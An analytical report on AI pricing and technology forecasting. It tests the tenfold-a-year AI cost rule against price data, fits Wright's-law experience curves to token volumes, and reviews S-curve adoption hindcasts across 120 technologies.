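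*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) provides stronger evidence of a slowdown. Zhu estimated each model's capability from 64 benchmarks, then regressed log price on capability and month. The price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. All of the decline came in 2025, half of it in two months when cheap new models appeared, and there was no measurable fall in the first seven months of 2026. When Zhu left out six benchmarks that developers may have trained their models on, the estimated fall shrank to between 29% and 32% a year.

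Zhang and colleagues used a similar method on OpenRouter data from February 2024 to October 2026 and found that prices fell 71% a year. Their period includes the 2024 price war, and they gave more weight to the most-used models. Zhu found that weighting by use makes the fall steeper, at least in the one subset of models where this could be checked.

Measures of the lowest cost of doing a task show no slowdown in its decline. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found an average fall of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* used Artificial Analysis's cost per task and reported in August 2026 that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier, and that the decline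 was speeding up.

These results can all be true because Zhu's index describes typical list prices across the market, while the two task-based estimates describe the lowest prices available. A new model can also answer with fewer tokens, which lowers the price per task but not per token. Zhu tried to measure prices per task and could not establish a decline, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Roodman's lowest costs, so the result is inconclusive. The evidence supports a 2026 slowdown in price declines for the average token, but not for the cheapest adequate answer.

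### Testing the tenfold rule

In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the tenfold rule to a much larger audience when he wrote in *Three Observations* that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months (quoted in Willison, 2025). His example was a 150-fold drop in the price per token from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. In Epoch AI's price data, GPT-4o was only 5 times cheaper than GPT-4 at launch. The smaller GPT-4o mini was 144 times cheaper, so Altman probably meant that model. GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4 on mathematics but scored lower on MMLU.

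A fair test starts from prices at the time. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, start from 31 January 2025, nine days before Willison quoted the essay. That day, OpenAI released a model that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. (They call it o3, but the model released that day was o3-mini.) Just under eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached about the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall according to Tabarrok (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. Under the tenfold rule, the price would have fallen 32-fold, to about $0.0095, and would not have reached $0.0004 until late 2027.

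For Appenzeller's own example, the rule erred in the opposite direction, predicting too low a price. Starting from $0.06 per million tokens in November 2024, it implies $0.0025 by late March 2026 and $0.0006 by November 2026. In March 2026, the cheapest paid model of any quality on OpenRouter cost $0.01 per million tokens, according to Du. The table adds two tests from Zhu's data on the lowest price per token among models above a fixed capability level.

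| What the buyer needs | Period | Forecast from the tenfold rule | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on GPQA Diamond, per question | January 2025 to mid-2026 | $0.0095 | $0.0004 | over 20 times too high |
| 42 on MMLU, per million tokens | November 2024 to March 2026 | $0.0025 | at least $0.01 | at least 4 times too low |
| Better than the median model of January 2025, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 3% of the starting price | 50% | 16 times too low |
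| Better than three-quarters of models in January 2025, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 3% of the starting price | 28% | 9 times too low |

The last row is uncertain because only seven models met that standard in January 2025. Still, the errors are far larger than the factor of two or so that is normal for solar panels over ten years. Roodman's average of 13-fold a year is close to the rule, so Appenzeller and Altman were about right on average, but the rate differs hugely between abilities.

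Errors of this size are roughly what we would expect from the record of older technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are noisier. Extending that pattern to a tenfold yearly fall (a rate of 2.3 in logarithms) implies yearly noise of about 1.75. With three years of data and an eighteen-month horizon, their formula gives a typical error of a factor of 14. This extrapolates far beyond the technologies they studied, so the close match shouldn't be taken too seriously. But anyone who quoted the tenfold rule in early 2025 should have attached a very wide range to it.

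Part of the error is predictable, because the price of a given score does not fall at a constant rate. The cheapest model that could match GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.13 in May 2024, a 290-fold fall in fourteen months. Seven months later, the lowest price was $0.12. A forecaster in early 2025 could have done better by using a faster rate for new abilities and a slower one for old abilities. Epoch AI's 40-fold rate for GPQA Diamond, published in 2025, gives $0.0012 for the 75% score, which is three times too high instead of more than twenty. But its estimated rates for other scores on the same benchmark were far higher, and a forecaster could not have told from the data which one to use.

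### Gartner's forecast for a model of fixed size

In March 2026 Gartner forecast that running a model with one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) would cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. A 90% fall over five years averages 37% a year, or 1.6-fold. That is much slower than the five- to tenfold estimates, but it doesn't contradict them because it concerns a different quantity.

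Gartner's forecast holds the model's size fixed, but a given ability gets cheaper in large part because the models that have it get smaller. Appenzeller noted that by 2024 a model with one billion parameters could beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion from three years earlier. That is a 5.6-fold reduction in size each year. The cost of an answer depends mainly on how many parameters the model uses to produce it, so if the cost at a given size also falls 1.6-fold a year, the cost of the ability falls 5.6 × 1.6, or about 9-fold. This is one example and not a measured average, but it shows that both estimates can be right.

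The forecast also concerns providers' costs, and Gartner expects providers to keep some of the savings instead of passing them on in lower prices. It says AI agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot, so it expects total spending on inference to rise even as tokens get cheaper.

The fall in cost at a fixed model size could become the better guide for abilities that small models already have. Another 175-fold reduction in size would leave fewer than six million parameters to do the work of GPT-3, which seems implausible. Once models can't shrink further, costs can fall only as fast as they do at a given size. The 1.7-fold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues found for the lowest scores on GPQA Diamond is already close to Gartner's 1.6-fold. A company that uses AI to sort emails should probably plan on rates near those, while a company whose task only the newest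 models can do may well see its price fall more than tenfold within a year.

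## Does cumulative use predict the price of AI?

The tenfold rule doesn't explain why AI should get cheaper at that speed, so it can't help a forecaster judge when the decline might slow. An experience curve can help, because if serving more tokens makes AI cheaper, prices should fall more slowly when growth in use slows.

Suppose that cumulative tokens grow 50-fold in a year while the price at fixed capability falls tenfold. The exponent in Wright's law is then

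w = log 10 / log 50 = 0.59

and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.59), or about 33%. While tokens keep growing 50-fold a year, Wright's law and the naive exponential give the same forecast. If growth in cumulative tokens slows to threefold a year, Wright's law predicts that prices will fall only 3^0.59, or 1.9-fold, each year, while the naive exponential still predicts tenfold. After three years, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $144 under Wright's law and $1 under the naive exponential.

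Both inputs come from published figures. The tenfold figure is the rule that Appenzeller and Altman popularised. The 50-fold figure comes from Google (2025), which reported that its monthly volume rose from 9.7 trillion tokens to over 480 trillion in a year. This volume includes Google's own products and its APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software uses its models. However, the 50-fold figure measures growth in monthly volume, while Wright's law is based on cumulative volume.

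### Estimating cumulative tokens

Google has disclosed enough monthly token totals for a rough estimate of cumulative use. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* reports 980 trillion tokens a month in June 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion (1,300 trillion) that autumn. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), gave a figure of over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The cumulative totals below assume steady percentage growth between these dates, and 50-fold yearly growth before May 2024.

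| Date | Tokens a month (trillions) | Estimated cumulative tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 | 30 |
| May 2025 | 480 | 1,480 |
| June 2025 | 980 | 2,180 |
| October 2025 | 1,300 | 6,700 |
| May 2026 | 3,200 | 21,500 |

The results depend on the first cumulative figure, which is a guess. If Google's volume had only tripled each year before May 2024, it would have processed about 106 trillion tokens by then. Its cumulative total would have grown 15-fold over the next year instead of 50-fold, and the same tenfold price fall would imply a learning rate of 45%.

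Other companies have disclosed less. A Barclays analyst quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* estimated that Google processes by far the most tokens of any AI developer, though OpenAI had more than twice Gemini's volume among consumers. The news site The Stack reported that OpenAI's APIs were handling more than 15 billion tokens a minute at the end of March 2026, or about 650 trillion a month. Google's APIs handled 16 billion a minute that quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

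The learning rate depends only on growth, so leaving out other companies matters only if they grew at a different rate from Google. The whole industry probably grew less than 50-fold, because OpenAI already had a large business in 2024, when Google's volume was small. a16z's *The State of AI* reports that OpenRouter's volume rose from roughly 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion, but OpenRouter is a small part of the market. Google processed about 100 trillion tokens a day in May 2026.

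A token is also a poor unit of experience because the number of tokens in an answer changes. The Decoder cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. If every request had grown that much, a 50-fold rise in tokens would mean only a threefold rise in requests, and a tenfold price fall would imply a learning rate of 77%. That is an extreme case, but the estimated learning rate depends heavily on whether we count tokens or requests.

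### The learning rate with sourced inputs

To fit an experience curve, the token and price figures must cover the same period. Gundlach and colleagues' prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and by the estimates above, Google's cumulative tokens grew about 42-fold a year between May 2024 and November 2025. Zhu's index of typical token prices runs from January 2025 to July 2026. Google's cumulative tokens grew about 17-fold a year over that period, if their growth is extended by two months to cover all of it.

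| Price measure | Fall in price a year | Growth in cumulative tokens a year | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a benchmark score, low estimate (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5-fold | 42-fold | 26% |
| Cost of a benchmark score, high estimate (Gundlach and colleagues) | 10-fold | 42-fold | 35% |
| Typical price per token at a given capability (Zhu) | 1.7-fold | 17-fold | 12% |

Each of these learning rates comes from only two numbers, a rate of price decline and a rate of token growth, and by Sahal's identity any two steady trends produce an exponent. The rates are therefore no evidence for Wright's law, even though they look plausible next to the 23% for solar modules and 44% for transistors. Assuming slower token growth before May 2024 would raise the first two learning rates to 32% and 42%, even with the same token figures.

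Published work does little to narrow the range. Some informal estimates of a learning rate for AI are just the yearly fall in a few list prices. They use no production figures, so they are equivalent to the naive exponential. They also tend to mix models of very different ability, so they don't measure the price at fixed capability.

There seems to be no published hindcast that fits Wright's law to AI prices and token volumes and scores it on later data, but a crude version is possible. In May 2025, a forecaster could have calculated the 33% learning rate from the tenfold rule and Google's 50-fold growth. Over the following year, Google's cumulative tokens grew 14.5-fold. Given that growth, Wright's law predicts a 4.8-fold price fall, while the naive exponential predicts a tenfold fall.

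| Measure of the outcome | Actual fall in a year | Naive exponential (predicts 10-fold) | Wright's law (predicts 4.8-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a given ability (CatalystNeuro, year to August 2026) | 30-fold | price 3 times too high | price 6 times too high |
| Typical price per token (Zhu, January 2025 to July 2026) | 1.7-fold | price 6 times too low | price 3 times too low |

The naive exponential does better on the measure in the first row, and Wright's law does better on the other. The first row is the fairer comparison, because the tenfold rule is also about the cheapest adequate model. This gives the naive exponential a slight edge, but the comparison covers only one year and uses one company's tokens to represent the whole industry. Wright's law was also given the actual token volume, which a forecaster would have had to predict. A forecaster who expected 50-fold growth to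 continue would have got the same forecast from both methods.

### What counts as experience

Wright measured experience by the number of aeroplanes built, which was an obvious choice. In AI, experience could mean tokens served, chips made, computation used for research, or models trained. The table shows the learning rate that each measure would imply if the price at fixed capability fell tenfold a year. The growth rate for the number of models is an assumption, because nobody has a reliable count.

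| Measure of experience | Growth a year | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google's cumulative tokens, year to May 2025 | 50-fold | 33% |
| Google's cumulative tokens, year to May 2026 | 14.5-fold | 45% |
| Computation in frontier training runs | 5-fold | 63% |
| Cumulative AI chip output, 2025 | 3.4-fold | 73% |
| Models trained | 2-fold (assumed) | 90% |

Only cumulative tokens give a learning rate close to those of older technologies, but this is because tokens have grown fastest. Counting models would be especially misleading, since it would give a small experiment the same weight as a $500 million training run.

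It makes more sense to measure experience separately for each part of the price. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a 1.43-fold yearly fall in price to cheaper chips, a roughly threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to thinner margins. For chips, the natural measure is cumulative output. It grew 3.4-fold a year, so a 1.43-fold fall gives a learning rate of 18%, close to the 13% to 17% from Epoch AI's chip data.

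For algorithms, the natural measure of experience is computation spent on research, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. Nobody publishes a full series, so the computation used in frontier training runs has to stand in for it. Algorithms improve threefold a year while that computation grows fivefold, which gives a learning rate of 38%. If growth in computation slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip makers are adding capacity, algorithms would improve 1.9-fold a year. With chips still getting 1.43-fold cheaper each year, the price of AI would fall about 2.7-fold a year, compared with 4.3-fold now.

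If use grew only threefold a year but research continued at its present speed, an experience curve based on tokens would predict slower price declines, while one based on research would not. Experience curves shouldn't be used to forecast margins, because margins depend on competition.

### Does serving customers make AI cheaper?

Workers who built aeroplanes got faster because they repeated the same task. A language model doesn't learn this way by default, since its weights stay fixed while customers use it. If cumulative use lowers the cost of AI, it must do so through the people who build and run the models.

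One way use could lead to learning is through feedback. Pichai reported that Google's developers were using half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion in May, and that this "created a powerful feedback loop" for improving Gemini 3.5. People who use a model for their own work find its faults quickly, and records of successful work can become training material. But this use came from Google's staff, and three trillion tokens a day is only about 3% of the company's total volume, so it is better evidence for learning from intensive internal use than from billions of ordinary requests.

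Large volumes can also lower cost directly. A server handles many requests at once, so a busy one spreads its cost over more tokens. High volume also justifies specialised equipment. Google designed its newest inference chip, the TPU 8i, separately from the training version. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes running high-volume work on cheaper hardware for cents per million tokens.

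However, these savings come from scale, so they depend on current volume. Once the servers are full and the special chip exists, another trillion tokens lowers costs little further. An experience curve would wrongly project the early savings to continue, as it would for a factory that had reached its most efficient size.

Use could also lead to research indirectly. Lafond and colleagues cite an argument by Sinclair and others (2000) that a company that has produced more in the past expects to produce more in future, which makes research into lower costs more worthwhile. This fits AI well, because a 1% saving on 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month is worth far more than a 1% saving on 9.7 trillion. But the research then depends on expected sales, and a company with rich investors could do the same research before it had any customers.

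Evidence from other technologies supports that objection. Lafond and colleagues report that Funk and Magee (2015) found significant technological improvement even where production experience had barely accumulated, and treat this as part of the case for time trends over experience curves. If technologies can improve before they are sold in quantity, large-scale production isn't necessary for improvement, though it could still have an effect once it begins. The war-production study found that production experience explained roughly half of the fall in cost.

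AI resembles Funk and Magee's cases in that most of the improvement happens before a product goes on sale. The price of a given ability usually drops when a new model launches, and the developer sets that launch price before the model has any customers. Afterwards, the list price of the same model falls by only about 14% a year, according to Zhang and colleagues, even as its cumulative tokens multiply. Sellers may keep some savings instead of cutting prices, so the true fall in cost could be larger, but it would have to be many times larger to account for a tenfold yearly fall in the price of an ability.

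Newcomers are also a problem for the idea that companies cut costs by learning from deployment. DeepSeek was about a year old when its V2 model helped set off the 2024 price war, and its models had been used very little compared with OpenAI's. Wright's law could still hold for the industry's total experience, since companies learn from one another's published work. But they publish mostly research results, which supports measuring experience by research rather than deployment.

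The benchmark data also fit poorly with the idea that use drives prices down. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell faster for competition mathematics, which few customers need, than for programming, which many pay for. Their estimate for programming is too uncertain for this to be more than a hint.

### Falling prices also increase use

Nordhaus's warning about reverse causality applies especially to AI, because buyers can switch to a cheaper model within minutes. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) reports that Chinese developers of open models drove nearly threefold growth in OpenRouter's token volume after March, while the company's revenue per token fell by about 60%. A simpler explanation than a steep experience curve is that cheap models attracted more use and customers moved to them from expensive ones.

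Even without any response from buyers, better algorithms increase the number of tokens that companies can serve. If every chip is busy, the number of tokens served equals the computation available divided by the computation per token. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year. If algorithms cut the computation per token to a third over the same period, the number of tokens served would rise 2.6 × 3, or 7.8-fold. Google's monthly volume rose 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026, which is close to that figure.

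In this example, algorithms and cheaper chips cut the price 4.3-fold (3 × 1.43). An analyst who compared that drop with the 7.8-fold growth in tokens would calculate a learning rate of 39%, even though experience serving tokens caused none of the drop.

### What would tell the two laws apart

Token growth has now changed enough to test Wright's law against the naive exponential. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) put Google's API traffic at seven billion tokens a minute, and Rijo reports nearly 32 billion a year later, a rise of about 4.6-fold. If Google's total monthly volume also grew 4.6-fold in the year to May 2027, its cumulative tokens would grow about 5.2-fold. With a learning rate of 33%, Wright's law would then predict a 2.6-fold fall in price over that year, while the naive exponential predicts a tenfold fall.

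Those forecasts differ by a factor of nearly four, but one year of prices is unlikely to show which is more accurate. Farmer and Lafond's formula, extrapolated to a technology that improves this fast, gives a typical one-year error of a factor of about 7.5 with three years of data. Tracking the prices of many abilities would average out some of the noise, but only some, because a cheap new model can lower dozens of prices at once.

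A better test would compare abilities that people use heavily with abilities they rarely use, over the same years and on the same chips. If the heavily used ones became cheaper faster, that would support the idea that deployment lowers costs through learning. Researchers would need token volumes by type of task, which a routing service is well placed to provide. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2026) have already studied more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic from one such service, OpenRouter.

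If developers stopped training new models for a year while customers kept using the old ones, the two main candidate measures of experience, tokens served and research computation, would give different price forecasts. Cumulative tokens would keep growing, so a curve based on them would predict that prices continue to fall. A curve based on research computation would predict that most of the fall stops, leaving only the gains from cheaper chips and better ways of running existing models. The six-week pause at Anthropic is far too short to show which forecast is right.

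## Adoption forecasts tested on 120 technologies

Sandberg and colleagues concluded that S-curve forecasts tend to be poor unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. Adoption, unlike costs, has a ceiling, so an S-curve should forecast it better than the naive exponential, but the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

### Why early fits put the ceiling too low

On a logistic curve, percentage growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A product that starts at 30% annual growth still grows 28.5% a year at 5% of its ceiling and 27% at 10%. A forecaster has to detect that small drop to locate the ceiling from early data, but ordinary noise in annual figures is much larger. By half the ceiling, growth has fallen to 15%, and the slowdown is easy to detect.

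Wagenvoort measured the effect on forecasts by simulating 10,000 logistic curves with a known ceiling, early growth of 30% a year and random noise of about 10%. When the 50 years of data ended at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40% of the true value, and half the estimates lay between 20% and 55% of it. The median stayed too low until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve.

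In those simulations the inflection point was ten years away, but the median fit put it at seven. That forecast followed the true curve up to about 20% of the ceiling and then flattened too early. Wagenvoort suggests that this may help explain Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

These figures come from a fitting method that matches the simulated noise. Forecasters often use ordinary least squares instead, fitting the curve directly to the adoption figures. The median ceiling from least squares was 70% of the true value, but a quarter of the estimates were at least 20 times too high, so scatter is a bigger problem than bias for this method.

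### Correcting the bias

In these simulations, fits to early data still gave roughly the right growth rate and noise level, and Wagenvoort's correction relies on this. The forecaster fits an S-curve to the real data, then simulates many curves with the same growth rate and noise but a known ceiling. They cut the simulated curves off at different stages, fit each one, and calculate the average ratio of estimated to true ceiling at each stage. They then find the stage at which the simulated fits put the inflection point as far away as the real fit does, and divide the real fit's ceiling by the average ratio at that stage. If the real fit gives a ceiling of 40 million users and the ratio is 0.4, the corrected ceiling is 100 million.

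In the simulations, this brought the median estimate close to the true value even when adoption had reached only 5% of its ceiling. The estimates still varied a lot, with half between 60% and 125% of the true value. The method also requires the forecaster to know what kind of noise the data contain.

Wagenvoort applied the correction to solar capacity and projected growth from 1,852 gigawatts in 2024 to 9,035 in 2030, compared with 6,699 in the International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario. For electric cars, the corrected curve projected a rise in the share of new sales from about 20% in 2024 to about 70% in 2030. Wagenvoort presents these as demonstrations of the method. The solar data were about five times as noisy as the main simulations, and the correction worked less well even when the noise in those simulations was only doubled. The electric car series had only 15 observations.

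The solar forecast implies growth of 30% a year for six years, about as fast as solar has been growing. Correcting the S-curve's bias therefore brought its forecast close to that of a naive exponential.

### Borrowing information from finished S-curves

Forecasters can also deal with an uncertain ceiling by using the record of older technologies. Wagenvoort and colleagues did this in their August 2026 paper, and Wagenvoort's thesis contains an earlier version with detailed error tables. They collected 1,362 data series on 339 technologies and kept 120 of the technologies, including canals, sewing machines, crop harvesters, nuclear weapons and mobile phones. Thirty came from industry, 19 each from transport and agriculture, 17 from health, 15 from energy and 10 from information and communications technology.

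Each series needed at least ten observations, including five from before adoption reached 35% of the estimated ceiling. Adoption also had to have reached at least 80% of that ceiling. The researchers kept one series per technology and dropped those that were too erratic or showed no clear levelling off.

The forecasts use the Bertalanffy-Richards curve with β set to 2/3 for every technology, which puts the inflection point at about 46% of the ceiling. This single shape, with a different speed, ceiling and starting date for each technology, explained 93% of the variation in the data. However, logistic and Gompertz curves fitted the past data nearly as well, so the case for this shape depends on the hindcasts.

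Each Bayesian forecast starts with a prior, a range of values that the forecaster considers plausible before seeing the product's own data, and the data then narrow that range. The prior for the ceiling is very wide, with a most likely value of 36 times current adoption. When growth is still close to exponential, the data barely narrow this range, so the forecast ceiling depends heavily on the prior. Wagenvoort and colleagues checked their priors against the same 120 technologies.

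For the hindcasts, the researchers cut each series when adoption reached 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its eventual ceiling and forecast the rest. Only 68 technologies had the required five observations by the 5% stage, while all 120 had them by 50%. The researchers identified these stages in hindsight. Someone forecasting in real time, including for AI adoption, doesn't know whether today's figure is 5% or 50% of the ceiling.

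### Errors at each stage of adoption

The table shows the median factor error of forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling, when actual adoption later reached each level.

| Actual adoption, as a share of the ceiling | Bertalanffy-Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

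The August paper states that forecasts are typically within a factor of two, even when made at 5% of the adoption ceiling. The thesis figures support this only soon after the forecast. Once adoption reaches a quarter of its ceiling, the typical error is a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. The mistake may come from reading a logarithmic error of 1 as an error of 100%, when it is a factor of 2.7. The solar forecast changed between the two versions of the paper, so the error figures may have changed too.

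Forecasts made later were better. The next table averages the errors over all later stages of adoption.

| Adoption when the forecast was made | Bertalanffy-Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the ceiling | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Forecasts made at 10% of the ceiling are therefore typically off by about a factor of two. The errors from 5% are also reasonably small given how far ahead some of the forecasts look, with a typical error of a factor of 2 to 2.5 for horizons of 5 to 30 years. The typical error in ten-year forecasts of solar module costs is about as large.

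The errors are largest in the middle of the curve because growth estimates from early data were too low, by about a quarter in the median case. A forecast that climbs too slowly is furthest below actual adoption when adoption is rising fastest, and it partly catches up once adoption levels off.

Knowing the ceiling doesn't solve this. In a separate test, Wagenvoort supplied the true ceiling and fitted only the growth rate and timing. With data up to 2.5% of the ceiling, the median forecast put the 25% mark 4.7 years too late and the 90% mark 12.1 years too late. With data up to 10%, the errors shrank to 1.1 and 6.0 years.

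### Comparison with the other curves

The Gompertz curve had the smallest errors in forecasts made at 10%, 25% and 50% of the ceiling. Wagenvoort discounts this result because Gompertz forecasts run too low, which can make their errors look smaller. In the median case, Gompertz forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling were about half the actual outcome. But at 25%, Gompertz forecasts were about 12% too low while Bertalanffy-Richards forecasts were about 12% too high, and at 50% Gompertz was the less biased of the two. Gompertz would therefore have been the better choice for a central forecast of a product already at a quarter of its ceiling, though its early forecasts and prediction intervals are worse.

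The Bass model did much worse than the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, and its forecasts were far too low. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Bass model because Wagenvoort used priors designed for the other curves. The model also did poorly in *A Theory-Driven Generalist Forecaster Cuts MAE by One Third Versus Bass*, a preprint on 21 technologies used in American households. The preprint's method had average errors 34% smaller than those of the Bass model, which could be fitted in only 513 of 840 trials. The Bass model won on five products, including colour television, the internet and mobile phones, which all spread very quickly along a textbook S-curve. Above 95% adoption, assuming no further change was very hard to beat. The preprint tests its author's own method, and the code is available only on request, so its main result needs an independent check.

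Wagenvoort also explains why earlier studies disagreed about the right curve. If many technologies follow logistic curves at different speeds and from different starting dates, averaging their growth rates mixes technologies at different stages. The average then declines steadily from the start, as on a Gompertz curve. In a simulation, pooling 120 Bertalanffy-Richards curves produced this pattern even though none was a Gompertz curve.

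### The missing comparison with the naive exponential

The hindcasts of 120 technologies compared S-curves only with each other, not with the naive exponential, so they can't directly show whether S-curves forecast adoption better.

As a rough calculation, suppose a technology follows the Bertalanffy-Richards curve exactly, with an early growth rate of 21% a year, the median for technologies outside information and communications. When adoption reaches 5% of its ceiling, a forecaster assumes the current growth rate will continue.

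| Actual adoption, as a share of the ceiling | Years after the forecast | Naive exponential forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1.03 |
| 25% | 10 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 17 | 2.2 |
| 70% | 23 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 32 | 18 |

Real data are noisy, so the naive exponential's actual errors would be larger than these. But the S-curve method's typical error was already 2.5 at a quarter of the ceiling and 2.8 at half. Early data also tend to understate later growth, which would offset some of the exponential's overshoot. The naive exponential would therefore probably have been competitive with the S-curve method until a technology reached about half its ceiling, after which it fails badly.

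Early adoption also looks close to exponential. Wagenvoort tested 131 series for a change in growth rate during the first 10% of adoption and found no statistically significant change in 89% of them. Many of these series have only a few early observations, so the test could easily have missed a gradual slowdown. Where growth did change, it was usually very fast below about 0.5% of the ceiling and then slowed to a steadier rate.

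### How reliable the prediction intervals were

A forecast that misses by a factor of 2.5 can still be useful if its prediction interval is wide enough. Wagenvoort and colleagues checked the intervals by finding the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome fell. Over many well-calibrated forecasts, 10% of outcomes fall below the 10th percentile, half below the 50th, and so on. The table shows the largest gap between these expected shares and the observed ones, in percentage points.

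| Adoption when the forecast was made | Largest gap, original intervals | Largest gap, widened intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the ceiling | 30 | 14 |
| 10% | 22 | 10 |
| 25% | 22 | 14 |
| 50% | 17 | 12 |

The original intervals were too narrow at the top, as adoption exceeded the high forecasts more often than it should have. The researchers therefore widened each interval, more above the central forecast than below it, and left the central forecast unchanged. They chose the amount of widening using the same 120 technologies, but the gaps barely changed when they set each technology's interval using only the others. With 68 independent technologies, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 16 points, so the widened intervals are reasonably good.

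Widening reduced the gap for Gompertz intervals made at 5% of the ceiling from 60 points to 38. After widening, logistic intervals were about as good as Bertalanffy-Richards intervals, but the amount of widening they needed depended more on which technologies were in the sample.

When the researchers repeated the exercise on simulated technologies that followed their model exactly, the intervals needed almost no widening. Real technologies therefore depart from the model in ways that the original intervals did not account for.

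### Failures and nuclear power

The 80% rule excluded technologies still far below their estimated ceilings. It would include a product that levelled off with few users, but people seldom collect decades of statistics on such products. Wagenvoort and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards successful technologies and warn that forecasts for technologies outside their database may be less accurate.

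They repeated the hindcasts on 154 technologies, restoring the series they had dropped for erratic data or an unclear ceiling. The results were similar, so their judgements about data quality had little effect. The repeat doesn't test the forecasts on failed technologies, because the restored series had also passed the 80% rule.

The bias matters most for young products. The prior assumes that the ceiling is above current adoption, probably far above it. If a product with 10 million users is about to stall, the method will forecast too much growth, and the hindcasts can't show how often this happens. The researchers also deleted the years of decline from series such as telegrams and steamships, so the method can't forecast when a successor will replace a technology.

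Forecasts can be far too high when growth later slows abruptly, as it did for nuclear power. Based on data up to 1974, when nuclear energy was growing by about 30% a year, the median forecast for 2024 was about 11,000 terawatt-hours of useful energy. The actual figure was about 2,500, which was still in the lower part of the 95% interval. A forecast from 1984, five years after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, was reasonably accurate because the data by then showed the slowdown.

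Wagenvoort argues, correctly, that no method based only on past adoption could have anticipated the accidents and the regulation that followed. The interval therefore has to be wide enough to cover such events. Wagenvoort adds that these disruptions are rare in the database partly because of how the researchers selected it, so intervals based on this record may be too narrow for a technology that faces serious safety or political risks.

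### Ceilings that move

The forecasts for gas and hydropower erred in the opposite direction. The two sources' shares of the world's energy had nearly levelled off, but total energy demand kept growing by about 2% a year. In a 30-year hindcast, an S-curve with a fixed ceiling gave intervals that were too low, even after widening. Letting the ceiling grow by 2% a year, which raises it 1.8-fold over 30 years, gave forecasts close to the outcome.

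This approach works only when the market's growth is predictable and the technology keeps its share. Oil use, for example, grew more slowly than the market, so its share fell. A forecaster can avoid some of this difficulty by forecasting the technology's share, but must then forecast the market's size separately.

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an older study of about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries, found that adoption does not follow a logistic curve when measured by how intensively people use a technology. A household that buys its first telephone counts as one new adopter, but its call minutes can keep growing for decades.

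Wagenvoort's results are somewhat more favourable to S-curves. Of the 120 series, 42 measure shares and 78 measure quantities such as tonnes or passenger journeys, and the Bertalanffy-Richards curve fitted both groups about equally well. The two studies may be compatible, since the Bertalanffy-Richards curve with β of 2/3 isn't logistic. But the database included only quantity series that had levelled off, so they can't be used to estimate how often intensity of use keeps growing.

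### Regularities or laws?

Wagenvoort and colleagues call the shape of S-curves "remarkably universal". Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues that S-curves are empirical regularities and should not be treated as causal mechanisms or universal laws. If something like contagion between adopters produced every S-curve, a forecaster could expect a new product to complete its curve, but there is no such guarantee if the curves only summarise how successful products spread.

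Tankwa attributes most of the trouble to how people interpret the curves. One common mistake is to treat the total in use, annual sales and market share as interchangeable. On a logistic curve, yearly additions to the total peak when adoption reaches half the ceiling, then fall. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to annual sales could therefore mistake the peak in sales for the product's ceiling, when only half of the eventual users have adopted.

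Another mistake is to say that adoption is "speeding up" without specifying whether this means percentage growth or yearly gain. If a product's adoption initially grows 30% a year, its percentage growth falls from 27% to 24% a year as it goes from 10% to 20% of its ceiling, while its yearly gain rises from 2.7 to 4.8 percentage points. One analyst can correctly say that adoption is accelerating and another that it is slowing.

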